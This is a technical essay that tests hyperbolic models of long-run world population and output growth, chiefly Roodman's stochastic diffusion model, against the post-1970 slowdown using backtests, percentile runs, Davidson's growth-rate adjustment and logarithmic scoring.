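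Garfinkel accepted both criticisms and proposed a test. Given perfectly accurate data, he would call the record consistent with hyperbolic growth only if a fit to population from 5000 BCE to 1700, with a plausible model of the noise, gave a B not significantly below 0.5. Elsewhere in the discussion he reported a rough fit of this kind to data up to 1700, which put B between about −0.2 and 0.5, though he gave the result little weight. That range includes 0 and has 0.5 at its upper edge, so data this poor can't separate steady growth from fairly strong acceleration. Worse data also make the test easier for a hyperbolic model to pass, because they widen the range of plausible values for B.

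Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed partly because they had different aims. Garfinkel wanted to know whether Kremer's theory explains the Industrial Revolution. He thought almost all the relevant data came from before 1700, because every rival theory already accepts that growth rose afterwards. Roodman wanted to extrapolate, and it would make no sense to do that without the most recent and most reliable data. The slowdown is therefore central to Roodman's test but outside Garfinkel's.

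### Why a model has to specify its errors

A model that puts no limits on its error term fits any data, so no data can refute it. Suppose someone claims that world population follows an S-curve that levelled off at 2.5 billion in 1950. The actual population was 3.0 billion in 1960, 5.3 billion in 1990 and 7.9 billion in 2020. If the claim is only that population equals the curve plus an error, it still holds exactly, with errors of 0.5, 2.8 and 5.4 billion. Roodman makes the same point with the Manhattan skyline, whose profile would also fit if the errors could be any size.

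The claim becomes testable once it restricts the errors. Standard regression assumes that errors average zero and that each is independent of the date and of earlier errors. If positive and negative errors are also equally likely, the chance of six positive errors in a row is 1 in 64. The S-curve's errors in 1960, 1975, 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020 are all positive, and each is larger than the last. This kind of dependence between successive errors, called serial correlation, usually means that the curve has the wrong shape, even if no single error is very large.

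There is an important exception. If a plague kills a quarter of a population that otherwise always grows 1% a year, the population stays a quarter below its old curve forever. Every later error in the level is negative, although the growth law never changed. Kremer therefore predicted growth from each observation to the next and checked whether the remaining errors were independent. Roodman knew of no other earlier work on this question with proper statistical tests.

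Roodman still found Kremer's method inconsistent, because when growth depends on size, a shock also changes later growth. If a lucky decade leaves the economy 10% larger and B is 0.55, growth in the next decade will be about 5% faster, which makes the economy larger again. Over a century, these effects give the distribution of outcomes a long upper tail. Kremer's regression uses the same simple error distribution for short and long intervals, so someone who relies on it may call an outcome nearly impossible when it is only unusual. Roodman's diffusion model instead applies a shock at every moment and derives the distribution for any interval. GWP was above most of that model's forecasts for much of the nineteenth century and has been below most of them since 1990.

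A modeller could respond by letting shocks persist. Christiano thinks a stagnant doubling of the economy is more likely to be followed by another, and that Roodman's forecasts are too confident because they treat doublings as independent. This amendment is reasonable if the modeller estimates the persistence from data before the slowdown, but if they choose it afterwards to make the slowdown look ordinary, the slowdown no longer tests the model.

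### Does infinity only mark where the model stops?

Defenders of hyperbolic models often reply that nobody should take the infinity literally. Roodman compares the models to classical physics, which works well at ordinary speeds but goes wrong near the speed of light. He quotes Johansen and Sornette, who describe singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Their example is a spinning coin, which wobbles faster and faster as it settles. In the idealised equations it would complete infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but in reality friction and air drag become important near the end and stop it. They likewise treat the fall in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the world is already close enough to the singularity for similar effects to matter.

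The argument is right about infinity, but the limit has to be specified in advance. Anyone can calculate, before running an experiment, that classical mechanics will be off by about half a percent at a tenth of the speed of light. Johansen and Sornette name no quantity comparable to speed for population, and no level at which their model should begin to fail. Their date also depends partly on the slowdown itself. When they fitted their formula to data ending in 1970, the result differed markedly from the others. They took their estimate of 2052, give or take ten years, from data sets that run to 1980 or later. Their scenarios for what comes next include a severe recession, a smooth move to an ecologically sustainable society, and renewed acceleration after humans settle other planets, so it is hard to think of an outcome that would count against them.

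The obvious candidates for a limit don't fit the timing either, because both models failed at growth rates the world had already reached. Human reproduction allowed population growth of 2.1% a year, since the world reached that rate in 1968. The 1960 curve did not require 2.1% until 1979, but population growth fell below the curve in about 1975. A GWP curve with a B of 0.55 and a blow-up in 2047 does not require 5% growth until about 2010, but GWP growth fell behind it in the 1990s, decades after the world had sustained close to 5%. If there was a limit, it must have been on something other than the speed of growth, such as income per person, and a defender of the models would have to specify what was limited and at what level.

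Roodman suggests two neglected factors: the time that innovations take to spread, and natural resources. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the hyperbolic equation to AI research that improves AI, and proves that in its models any fixed delay before improvements feed back prevents capability from reaching infinity in finite time. But growth keeps accelerating. In the long run, the logarithm of capability multiplies by a constant factor in each delay period, which is much faster than exponential growth. A lag can therefore explain why world output will not reach infinity, but not why growth stopped speeding up. When Roodman added natural resources as a stock that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed, neither of which the actual economy has done.

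### Rejection, comparison and rescue

A statistical test can reject a model without comparing it to an alternative, if the data would be too improbable under that model. With enough data, such tests will reject every simple model of world history, because none is exactly true. Asking whether a rival model fits the data better is often more useful. Suppose that fifty years of steady growth had a 5% chance under a hyperbolic model with shocks and a 50% chance under a rival. The slowdown would then multiply the odds in the rival's favour by ten. If the chance were also 5% under the rival, the slowdown would be no reason to switch.

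The main rival treats history as a series of distinct growth modes (foraging, farming and industry), each with its own typical growth rate. Christiano conceded that recent stagnation is unlikely under continuous acceleration and ordinary under constant growth within a mode. But he thought that economist Robin Hanson's version, which sums three exponential curves, also made the stagnation unlikely and fit the centuries after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. That may be true, but a theory that doesn't specify the transition's length or shape could fit almost any data, the same fault Roodman found in the phrase "roughly proportional". Garfinkel does cite formal models that avoid this problem, including one in which growth rises once industry overtakes agriculture.

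Even if Hanson's model of separate growth modes fits history better than a hyperbolic model, that would not be a reason to expect steady growth. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Cold Takes, the blog of Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, points out that Hanson extrapolated his modes to a new one in which the economy doubles every two weeks or less. This is a very rough guess, because he had only two earlier transitions to extrapolate from.

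When both models specify their errors, we can calculate how much data is needed to distinguish them. Li and colleagues do this for a model with a constant rate of new ideas and one with a rising rate. With their illustrative exponent of 0.39 and improvements of 10% each, their formula gives about 29 improvements for a 5% error rate, by which time capability has grown about fifteenfold. A real test would need more, because the formula assumes that the observer sees every improvement and knows the starting rate.

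Most failed models can be rescued by an amendment, so a rescue should be judged by whether the amended model makes new predictions that could turn out to be false. Moving the blow-up date later produces new predictions, but the date implied by population growth has moved by more than two years for every year since 1970. Johansen and Sornette made a risky forecast in 2001, when they extended their formula to the stock market. They expected the Dow Jones to reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. It first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, and in early 2026 it was around 50,000, about half the forecast, so the predicted acceleration did not happen. They had warned that extrapolation becomes unreliable close to the singularity, but again did not say how close.

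The conditional claim does better on this test because it makes predictions that the original model did not. If steady growth needs a growing population, growth in output per person at the frontier should eventually fade as the number of researchers stops rising. If machines could do the work of researchers, so that more output again led to more minds, growth should start to accelerate.

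## Could random shocks account for the slowdown?

Random shocks could account for how far GWP has fallen behind the hyperbolic model, but not for the pattern of the model's errors. The model that Roodman fitted to twelve thousand years of data gives roughly a one-in-five chance of growth as slow as that between 1990 and 2019, or slower. But growth was above the model's forecasts for most of 1820 to 1970 and has been below them since about 1990, and independent shocks rarely produce such long runs of errors in the same direction.

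The paper dates from 2020. Roodman posted it on a preprint server in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019.

### A growth model with luck in it

The diffusion model has three parts:

$$\text{growth rate} = sY^{B} + \delta + \text{random shock}$$

The first term is the scale effect from the ordinary hyperbolic model. The second, $\delta$, is a constant rate of depreciation or appreciation. The shock stands for everything else that speeds growth up or slows it down, from plagues to inventions. For a single instant, the equation is

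$$\frac{dY}{Y} = \left(sY^{B} + \delta\right)dt + \sigma Y^{B/2}\,dW$$

where $dW$ is a random number that averages zero and has a variance equal to the time elapsed, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shocks. Shocks at different moments are independent, so they partly cancel. Over four years their combined effect is typically twice as large as over one year, while the effect of the scale term is about four times as large. The trend therefore outweighs luck if the period is long enough.

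The factor $Y^{B/2}$ makes shocks larger in larger economies. Roodman chose this form because it gives an exact formula for the distribution of GWP at any later date, and he warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been. With his preferred estimates, the typical shock to a single year's growth is about 2 percentage points in 1500, 5 points in 1950 and 10 points in 2019. Actual growth has been much steadier. In his series, annual GWP growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%.

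Because a larger economy grows faster, shocks compound. If B is 0.55, an economy that suddenly becomes 10% larger has only about 95% as long to wait until its blow-up date. That brings the date forward by about 500 years if the wait was 10,000 years, as it might have been in the ancient world, but by only about 18 months if the wait was 30 years, as it might be today.

Roodman's essay includes twenty simulated histories that all start from the actual GWP of 10,000 BCE. One of them blows up by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't by 5000 CE. Simulations that start from 2019 vary much less. With the parameters set to their preferred estimates, about nine in ten futures blow up between 2039 and 2059. So chance could have moved the industrial revolution by a thousand years, but that doesn't mean it could easily produce fifty slow years now.

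### Fitting the model

Roodman fits the model using consecutive pairs of observations, such as 1820 and 1870. For any candidate values of $s$, $B$, $\delta$ and $\sigma$, the model gives a probability distribution for GWP in 1870, given GWP in 1820. He calculates how probable the actual 1870 figure is under those values, does the same for every pair, and picks the four values that make the whole series most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The method works for gaps of any length, which is useful because the first gap in his data is 5,000 years and the last is nine. He gives the oldest observations about a third as much weight as modern ones because they are so uncertain.

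His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950. They give the B of 0.55 used so far and a median blow-up date of 2047 (standard error eight years). Shocks can delay a blow-up in this model, but the probability that they prevent one, starting from GWP in 2019, is about $10^{-69}$.

Roodman also checked whether the method gives the right answer when the model is true. He simulated histories with a known B, sampled them at the same relative intervals as the real data, and fitted the model to each. The estimates were centred on the true value, with a spread of 0.05. Estimates from Kremer's older regression method had a spread of 0.136 on the same histories and were slightly too high on average. This is good evidence that the estimate of 0.55 is sound if GWP follows this kind of process, but it can't show that GWP does.

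The model fits the data much better than exponential growth does. Roodman tested this by setting $s$ to zero, which removes the scale effect and leaves constant average growth plus shocks. The test statistic was 61.7, and a value above about 3.8 rejects constant growth at the usual 5% level. But this has little bearing on the slowdown. The test compares accelerating growth with a single average growth rate for all twelve thousand years, which nobody in this debate defends. It doesn't test whether growth accelerated until the 1960s and then stopped accelerating.

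### Why the good fit is weak evidence

When Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This close fit deserves little weight here, for three reasons.

The simulations differ enormously. With the parameters held at their preferred estimates, GWP becomes infinite in about 900 CE in a history at the 60th percentile and in about 2200 in one at the 40th. A history that blows up between those dates is therefore within ten percentiles of the median. GWP would still look unremarkable on this graph if world growth stayed at 3% for the rest of this century.

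The simulations also use parameters that Roodman estimated from the same GWP series, so the median path would run close to the data even if the model were mediocre. The percentiles at different dates amount to something closer to one test than to thirty-five, because each level builds on the one before. A simulated economy in the middle of the range in 500 CE will probably be near the middle in 1000 CE too.

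A more useful calculation starts from 1990, when GWP was $27.1 trillion. Roodman's preferred estimates imply about a 19% chance that GWP in 2019 would be at or below its actual level of $73.6 trillion. Bad luck would therefore be a reasonable explanation if we considered only the level of GWP. However, the calculation somewhat favors the model, because the estimates come from data that include the slow decades.

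### The refitting test

Roodman avoids this circularity with a backtest. For each date, he uses only the data that come before it. For 1820, the test goes as follows:

1. Fit the model to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 1700.
2. Start from actual GWP in 1700, which was $397 billion, and simulate 10,000 paths to 1820. Each path uses slightly different parameters, to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates.
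3. Find the share of paths that end below actual GWP in 1820, which was $741 billion. This share is the forecast percentile, and for 1820 it is 95%.
4. Add 1820 to the data, refit the model, and forecast 1870 in the same way.

He does this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. The fitting often fails for earlier dates because there are too few observations. Every forecast starts from the actual level of GWP at the previous date, so a miss in one period doesn't carry over into the next. The test measures whether growth within each period was faster or slower than the model predicted. Forecasting several decades ahead is a different and harder test.

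If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and independent of one another. Roodman reports three in a row above the 90th percentile, for 1820, 1870 and 1913, and four low values from 1990 on. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

He shows the other results only as dots on a graph. But he also calculated a second set of percentiles from the single model he fitted to all the data through 2019, and his published estimates are enough to reconstruct these approximately. The fourth column below shows the reconstructed percentiles, and the third shows the growth rate that the scale term implies at the start of each period.

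| Year | Average growth since previous date | Model's rate at start of period | Percentile, model fitted to all data (approximate) | Percentile, model fitted to earlier data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 37 | |
| 1700 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 17 | |
| 1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 65 | 95 |
| 1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 73 | above 90 |
| 1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 99 | above 90 |
| 1940 | 2.2% | 1.2% | 87 | |
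| 1950 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 28 | |
| 1960 | 4.7% | 1.7% | 96 | |
| 1970 | 5.0% | 2.1% | 92 | |
| 1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% | 67 | |
| 1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 43 | low |
| 2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 34 | low |
| 2010 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 34 | low |
| 2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% | 22 | low |

The reconstructed values match both patterns that Roodman describes for this set, a steady rise from 1820 to 1913 and an unbroken fall from 1960. In these values, the slowdown arises because growth was about the same in the 2010s as in the 1970s, while the model's rate more than doubled as GWP grew.

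The two columns of percentiles differ most for 1820. Under a model fitted only to data through 1700, growth in the eighteenth century and the first years of the nineteenth is at the 95th percentile. Under a model fitted to all the data, the same growth looks ordinary, at the 65th percentile, because the model already reflects the industrial revolution.

Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, meaning that 5% of them ended higher, so the p-value for growth this fast is 0.05. If unusually slow growth would have surprised us equally, we have to count the bottom 5% as well, and the p-value is 0.10. The second figure is better for testing whether 1820 broke with the past in either direction, and it is weak evidence on its own. Among 14 dates, a correct model would produce one or two results this extreme by chance.

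### How surprising are the runs?

The runs are stronger evidence than any single date. If the percentiles were uniform and independent, the probability that four particular values would all be low, meaning in the bottom fifth, is $0.2^4$, or 0.0016. A run of four low values could start at any of 11 positions among the 14 dates, so the chance of such a run somewhere is at most $11 \times 0.0016$, or about 2%. A more exact calculation that doesn't count longer runs twice gives 1.4%.

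The answer depends heavily on how low the four values are:

| Where all four values lie | Chance for four given dates | Chance of such a run among 14 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 0.16% | 1.4% |
| Bottom quarter | 0.4% | 3% |
| Bottom third | 1.2% | 9% |
| Bottom half | 6% | 35% |

The bottom fifth is probably too strict a threshold. Roodman reports that a model fitted only to data through 2000 has a B of 0.595 and a median blow-up in 2031. That fit implies that GWP would nearly double between 2000 and 2010, but it rose 46%. If the shocks are about as large as in his preferred fit, 2010 still falls at about the 20th to 25th percentile. With shocks that large, a decade of growth at little more than half the predicted pace isn't very unusual. The run of low outcomes by itself is therefore a modest surprise, with a probability of perhaps 3% to 9%.

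The high run is less likely to occur by chance. The probability that three given values all exceed the 90th percentile is 0.001, and the chance of such a run somewhere among 14 dates is about 1%. A run of three and a separate run of four can fall among 14 dates in 72 ways, so the probability of getting both runs is at most about 1 in 9,000 if the low values are in the bottom fifth, and about 1 in 1,100 if they are in the bottom third.

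These numbers overstate the evidence, because the patterns were visible before anyone chose what to calculate. Nobody decided in advance to look for four low values after 1990 rather than, say, five low values after 1980 or a run of high values in the twentieth century. Even the starting date is uncertain, since the essay singles out the four values since 1990 while the technical paper describes the observations since 1960 as low. If twenty patterns would have seemed equally striking, we should multiply the probability by about twenty. The probability of the two runs together would still be 2% or less, but the recent run alone would no longer be notable.

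A better test doesn't depend on choosing a pattern. Using all 35 observations, Roodman tested whether each percentile in the preferred fit is independent of the one before, and rejected independence ($p = 0.007$). He also tested whether the percentiles are spread evenly and found no sign of a problem ($p = 0.49$), although he notes that so few observations might not reveal one. The data thus contain about as many high and low values as the model predicts, but high values tend to follow high ones and low values tend to follow low ones.

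The fall since 1960 is an extreme case of this. Seven independent values have a 1 in 5,040 chance of being in strictly descending order. That figure is fragile, because the values for 2000 and 2010 are almost identical and a small revision to the GWP data could reverse them. Six values in descending order would still have only a 1 in 720 chance. The descending order is also another pattern that somebody noticed after the fact.

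### Errors in both directions

If the model's only fault were the value of B, its forecasts would be consistently too high or consistently too low. Instead, they are too low for the nineteenth century and too high since 1990, so changing B can't correct both errors. Assuming larger random shocks would make each miss less improbable, but the misses would still come in long runs in the same direction.

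In the model's equation, a boom leads to even faster growth, and no later correction offsets the boom. Between 1950 and 1970, GWP rose from $5.3 trillion to $13.8 trillion, and the model's underlying rate rose from 1.7% to 2.8%. To explain what followed, the model needs a long stretch of good luck and then a separate long stretch of bad luck. Each is plausible enough by itself, but if shocks are independent, there is no reason to expect luck to last for decades or change so gradually.

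Refitting makes this worse for the recent decades, because when a model is fitted soon after a boom, its estimate of the scale effect includes some of the boom. Its forecasts then rise just as growth is slowing. The estimate of B was 0.595 with data through 2000 and fell to 0.55 with data through 2019.

Roodman's fit to world population has a similar difficulty. It gives nearly the same B as for GWP, 0.56, but a median blow-up date of 2175. For 1968, when population was growing 2.1% a year, the fitted model's underlying rate is only about 0.8%. The model therefore attributes most of the postwar population boom to favorable random shocks, and the slowdown to the end of those shocks. Its underlying rate is close to the actual growth rate for the 2010s, but for 2026 it is about 1.3%, compared with an actual 0.83%, and the gap is growing. The population fit also fails the test for independence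 even more clearly than the GWP fit does.

So the structure of the model is probably wrong, but it's unclear which part. Christiano suggests that good and bad spells may persist. Long runs of either would then be normal, and the slowdown could be a bad spell even if B is still above 0. Another possibility is that growth changes in a few large transitions. Roodman thinks richer models can explain the industrial revolution and the steadier growth since then better than his can. His example is the unified growth theory of the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, in which advancing technology raises the value of education and leads parents to have fewer children and invest more in each. In that theory, the process that caused the takeoff also slows population growth, so bad luck isn't needed to explain the slowdown.

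### Annual or decennial data

Fitting the diffusion model to annual rather than decennial data changes the results a lot. If the model were right, the choice would hardly matter, because the method allows for the length of each gap. Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. The last two columns below follow from his estimates.

| Data start | Data after 1950 | B | Median blow-up | Model's growth rate in 2019 | Typical yearly shock in 2019 |
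|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 5.0% | 6 points |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 8.5% | 14 points |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.4% | 5 points |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 7.1% | 10 points |

Using annual data moves the blow-up date from 2041 to 2060 in the million-year series, and from 2047 to 2073 in the shorter one. Raising or lowering all the old GWP figures in line with their uncertainty shifts the preferred date only within the range 2043 to 2050. The treatment of the last seventy years, for which the data are good, therefore matters much more than errors in the ancient data.

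Roodman mildly prefers decennial data because, he argues, annual figures mix short-term ups and downs with long-term growth. Economies tend to recover after recessions, so fast growth often follows a low level of GWP, and slow growth a high level. The model has no such rebound. Annual data exist only for the modern period, when GWP is high, so fitting the model to them could make the scale effect look weaker than it is and the estimate of B too low.

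That may be part of the explanation, but the last column of the table suggests another. Annual data show how small the shocks to world growth are. From 2011 to 2019, growth was between 2.9% and 4.3% every year. Under the preferred fit, with typical shocks of 9 or 10 points a year, growth in a single year would fall within a range that narrow only about 6% of the time, and nine years in a row would be practically impossible. When Roodman includes the annual data, the estimated shocks shrink by half or more. Smaller shocks make luck a less plausible explanation for decades of slow growth, so the method estimates a smaller scale effect instead. On this view, the lower B partly reflects real information about the slowdown that is lost with only one observation per decade.

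The preferred fit isn't meant to describe growth from year to year, so this mismatch doesn't refute it as a model of long-run change. Annual data also cause problems. They make up 69 of the 97 observations in the series that starts in 10,000 BCE, compared with 7 of 35 when the data are decennial, and the annual fits fail both the test for evenly spread percentiles and the test for independence. Someone who trusts the model could reasonably choose either the annual or the decennial version.

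But the choice between the decennial and annual fits affects how much of the slowdown we can attribute to random shocks. In the decennial fit, shocks are large enough to explain slow growth since 1990 but far too large for the actual yearly record. In the annual fit, shocks are closer to their real size, and the model's growth rate for 2019 is lower, at 4.4%, though still above the 3.6% the world averaged in the 2010s.

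## How would forecasts made at earlier dates have turned out?

Hyperbolic models would have given poor long-range forecasts of GWP from almost any date in the last century. Forecasts from 1913 or 1950 would have been far too low for 2019, and forecasts from 1970 or later far too high. Nobody appears to have published a long-range backtest of a hyperbolic model of GWP, but Roodman's estimates and data are enough for a rough one. The results count less against hyperbolic models than the slowdown alone would suggest, because simple rival models also forecast poorly from several of the same dates.

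### Why forecasts over decades are a harder test

In his own backtest, Roodman forecasts only as far as the next data point and then starts again from actual GWP, so errors don't accumulate from one forecast to the next.

His fit to data through 2000, with a median blow-up date of 2031, implies a GWP of about $71 trillion in 2010, which is 32% above the actual $53.7 trillion. Restarted from the actual 2010 figure, the same model gives about $115 trillion for 2019, which is 56% above the actual $73.6 trillion. Without the restart, it gives about $180 trillion, or two and a half times the actual figure. This total error is larger than the two separate errors multiplied together (about 2.1 times), because a model that puts GWP too high in 2010 also makes it grow too fast afterwards.

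A drawback of long horizons is that the range of outcomes also gets much wider. With Roodman's preferred parameters, the median forecast made in 1990 for 2019 is about $143 trillion. That is nearly twice the actual figure, which still lies at the 19th percentile of the forecast. So a median forecast can be wrong by a factor of two without counting strongly against the model. The twelve decades since 1900 also contain only four separate thirty-year periods to test, and overlapping periods mostly repeat the same evidence.

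### What a sound backtest needs

The choice of cutoffs can decide the result. A critic could pick 1970, at the end of the postwar boom, and a defender could pick 1950, after two wars and a depression. It's safer to fix a rule in advance, such as one cutoff per decade, and to report all the results.

At each cutoff, the tester should re-estimate every parameter, including B, using only data up to that date. A forecast from 2000 with Roodman's preferred parameters, which draw on data through 2019, puts actual GWP for 2019 at about the 21st percentile, which would look like moderately bad luck. If shocks are about as large as in his preferred fit, the parameters he estimated from data through 2000 put it near the 8th percentile, which would be fairly surprising.

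Refitting doesn't remove all hindsight. In 1998, the economic historian Brad De Long published the first GWP series covering a million years, so any earlier cutoff relies on data that nobody had at the time. People also chose which equations to try after seeing the twentieth century. Only a forecast published in advance avoids both problems, as von Foerster's population forecast did.

The test should score the whole probability distribution, not just its median. A common measure is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. An outcome with a forecast probability of 50% scores −0.7, one with 5% scores −3.0, and one with 0% scores minus infinity. The scores for successive forecasts add up, and a gap of 2.3 between two totals means that one model gave the actual record ten times the probability that the other did. A forecast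 scores poorly if its distribution is very wide, because it then gives little probability to any particular outcome, or if its distribution is narrow and the outcome falls outside it. A hyperbolic curve without random shocks can't be tested this way, because it gives zero probability to any outcome off the curve.

Finally, the score should be compared with a benchmark, and the obvious one is a forecast of steady growth at the recent rate, with shocks about as large as recent ones. If a hyperbolic model can't beat that forecast over several decades, its good fit to ancient history is no reason to use it to forecast the next few decades.

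### The receding blow-up date

Under the 1/g rule, with a B of 0.55, the years left until the blow-up equal 1/g divided by 0.55. Growth of 5% in 1965 gives 20/0.55, or about 36 years, which puts the blow-up near 2001. Growth of 3% in 2019 gives about 61 years, which puts it near 2080. The table gives forecasts for the dates in between, using average growth over each decade.

| Date of forecast | Growth rate | Implied blow-up date | Years left |
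|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5.0% | 2001 | 36 |
| 1975 | 3.8% | 2023 | 48 |
| 1985 | 3.1% | 2044 | 59 |
| 1995 | 3.1% | 2054 | 59 |
| 2005 | 3.9% | 2052 | 47 |
| 2019 | 3.0% | 2080 | 61 |

This arithmetic is illustrative, not a proper backtest. It holds B at a value nobody had estimated in 1965 and treats recent growth as the model's underlying rate, with no allowance for chance. The last row uses growth in a single year, and using the 2010s average of 3.6% instead would give a blow-up date near 2070.

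If the model is right, the predicted date should change only by chance, but it moved 79 years further into the future over 54 years. It moved closer only in the 2000s, when China and other poorer countries were catching up quickly.

Refitting the model shows the same pattern less strongly, because the estimates depend on thousands of years of data as well as on recent growth. Roodman's median blow-up date was 2031 with data through 2000 and 2047 with data through 2019, so over 19 years the date moved 16 years later and the time remaining shrank by only three years. The 2031 date also depends on the GWP series, since Roodman got 2022 when he used De Long's series instead of his own. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fitted a simple hyperbola to a version of De Long's data and got 2004.

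Random shocks would move the predicted date even if the model were right, but they should move it earlier about as often as later. One long delay is possible by chance. But a forecaster who has postponed the date in most decades since the 1960s should expect the next revision to be another delay, and build that into the forecast.

### Davidson's adjustment for current growth

In 2021 Davidson pointed out that the fitted model keeps forecasting too much growth because its forecasts depend only on the level of GWP. It would give the same forecast for two worlds with a GWP of $73.6 trillion, even if one were growing 1% a year and the other 10%. Growth was higher on average when GWP was higher, and GWP in 2020 was far above its twentieth-century average, so the model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%. That is faster than in any decade on record and about twice the average of the previous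 twenty years.

The high starting point matters a lot because hyperbolic growth is slowest at the beginning. Davidson measures the distance to explosive growth in doublings of the growth rate. Going from 2%, roughly the recent rate of GDP growth in the leading economies, to 7% takes about 1.8 doublings, and going from 7% to 24%, which is close to explosive growth, takes about another 1.8. The fitted model starts at about 7%, halfway along this scale, so it skips the first half, which takes about 65 years by the 1/g rule. The second half takes only about 18 years.

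He then forced the model to start from actual growth rates and recorded the median date at which growth first reaches 30% a year:

| Growth rate in 2020 | Median date of 30% growth (Davidson) | Date by the 1/g rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (unadjusted) | 2043 | 2040 |
| 3.5% | about 2075 | 2066 |
| 2% | about 2110 or later | 2105 |

He used two methods that he calls hacky. In the first, he multiplied the model's growth rate by a constant, two-sevenths for the 2% case, and got 2110. In the second, he used a different multiplier and got dates between 2120 and 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale. The 1/g rule gives similar answers because a constant multiplier leaves B unchanged, so 1/g still falls by 0.55 a year from the new starting point.

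The 3.5% case is the fairer comparison because the model describes GWP, which had grown about 3.5% a year. Starting from 2% makes sense only if one expects catch-up growth to end soon and thinks the leading economies set the pace. The adjustment delays explosive growth by about three decades when starting from 3.5%, and by nearly seven decades when starting from 2%.

Davidson puts more weight on the adjusted forecasts, but he doesn't claim that the adjustment improves the model. He warns that it may overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. If bad luck slowed growth over the last few decades, growth should return to the model's rate afterward, and a forecast that starts from 3.5% would be too low. How well would his adjustment have worked at earlier dates?

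### Forecasts of GWP in 2019

The next table gives forecasts of GWP in 2019, in trillions of dollars, from seven starting dates. The actual figure was 73.6. The fitted model uses Roodman's preferred parameters, which favors the model because those parameters come from data through 2019. The adjusted model has a B of 0.55 and starts from the growth rate of the previous decade (or of 1870 to 1913 for the first row), much as in Davidson's constant-multiplier method. The steady-growth forecast assumes that the same rate continues.

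| Forecast made in | Fitted model, median | Percentile of actual GWP in the fitted model | Adjusted hyperbolic model | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 16 | 89 | infinite by 2000 | 25 |
| 1950 | 26 | 86 | 8 | 8 |
| 1970 | 120 | 32 | infinite by 2007 | 153 |
| 1980 | 160 | 21 | about 400 | 87 |
| 1990 | 143 | 19 | 90 | 65 |
| 2000 | 114 | 21 | 74 | 66 |
| 2010 | 95 | 22 | 78 | 75 |

The fitted model's median forecast is too low for forecasts made from 1913 and 1950 and too high for those made from every later date. Its errors since 1970 range from about 30% to about 120%. But the forecast distribution is so wide that the actual outcome always falls within its middle 80%. The model would therefore pass a test based only on percentiles from every starting date, even though its forecasts are too inaccurate to plan around.

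Davidson's adjustment would have made the forecasts much better in 1990, 2000 and 2010, and much worse in 1950, 1970 and 1980. In 1970 the world economy had grown 5% a year over the previous decade, while the fitted model's rate was only 2.8%. Someone who adjusted the model to match recent growth would have forecast infinite output by 2007. So his warning about overcorrection is serious. Recent growth was a poor guide in 1970 because a boom was ending, and it could be a poor guide now if a slow period is ending.

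Steady-growth forecasts made in 1980 or later are off by less than 20%. Those made in 1950 and 1970 are far off, because growth was exceptionally slow in the 1940s and exceptionally fast in the 1960s. For both of these dates, the fitted model's median forecast is closer to the actual outcome. Averaging growth over a longer period would improve the steady-growth forecasts for these dates, but it would also have missed the postwar boom.

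The seven forecasts all have the same end date, so they are far from seven independent tests, but they are still enough to show that the hyperbolic model has done worse than steady growth for four decades. Neither kind of forecast did well before that.

From 1970, the fitted model's median forecast for 1990 is about $25 trillion, close to the actual $27 trillion. But by then the model's underlying growth rate was about 4%, while actual growth in the 1980s had been 3.1%. Because of this gap in growth rates, the forecast for 2019 was more than 60% too high. Von Foerster's population forecast failed in the same way, with the level staying on track for years after actual growth had fallen below the forecast rate.

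### The years since 2019

Roodman's data end in 2019, so later growth is the only evidence that could not have influenced his estimates. According to the IMF, world output fell about 3% in 2020, rose more than 6% in 2021, and has since grown between 3% and 4% a year. These rates compound to about 19% between 2019 and 2025. Without the pandemic, steady growth of 3.5% a year would have produced 23%.

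The fitted model's starting growth rate was 7%. By the 1/g rule, growth should have reached about 9% by 2025, and GWP should have risen about 60%. With random shocks, the median forecast rise is about 54%. GWP actually rose by about a third of the forecast amount, and its growth rate in 2025 was 3.5%.

The preferred fit allows typical shocks of 10 percentage points in a single year, so even a six-year forecast is very uncertain. The actual outcome lies near the 18th percentile of the forecast, the fifth in a run of low percentiles that began in 1990. It is stronger evidence against the model than the earlier ones in one respect, because people had noticed the run before the data for 2020 to 2025 existed. Still, a correct model would produce a result this low almost one time in five.

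The logarithmic score is less forgiving, because it takes account of how vague the forecast was. Consider the probability of a rise between 15% and 25%, a range that contains the actual outcome:

| Forecast made in 2019 | Probability of a 15–25% rise | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic model, decennial data after 1950 | about 8% | −2.5 |
| Hyperbolic model, annual data after 1950 | about 21% | −1.6 |
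| Steady growth of 3.5%, with shocks like those of 1990–2019 | about 68% | −0.4 |

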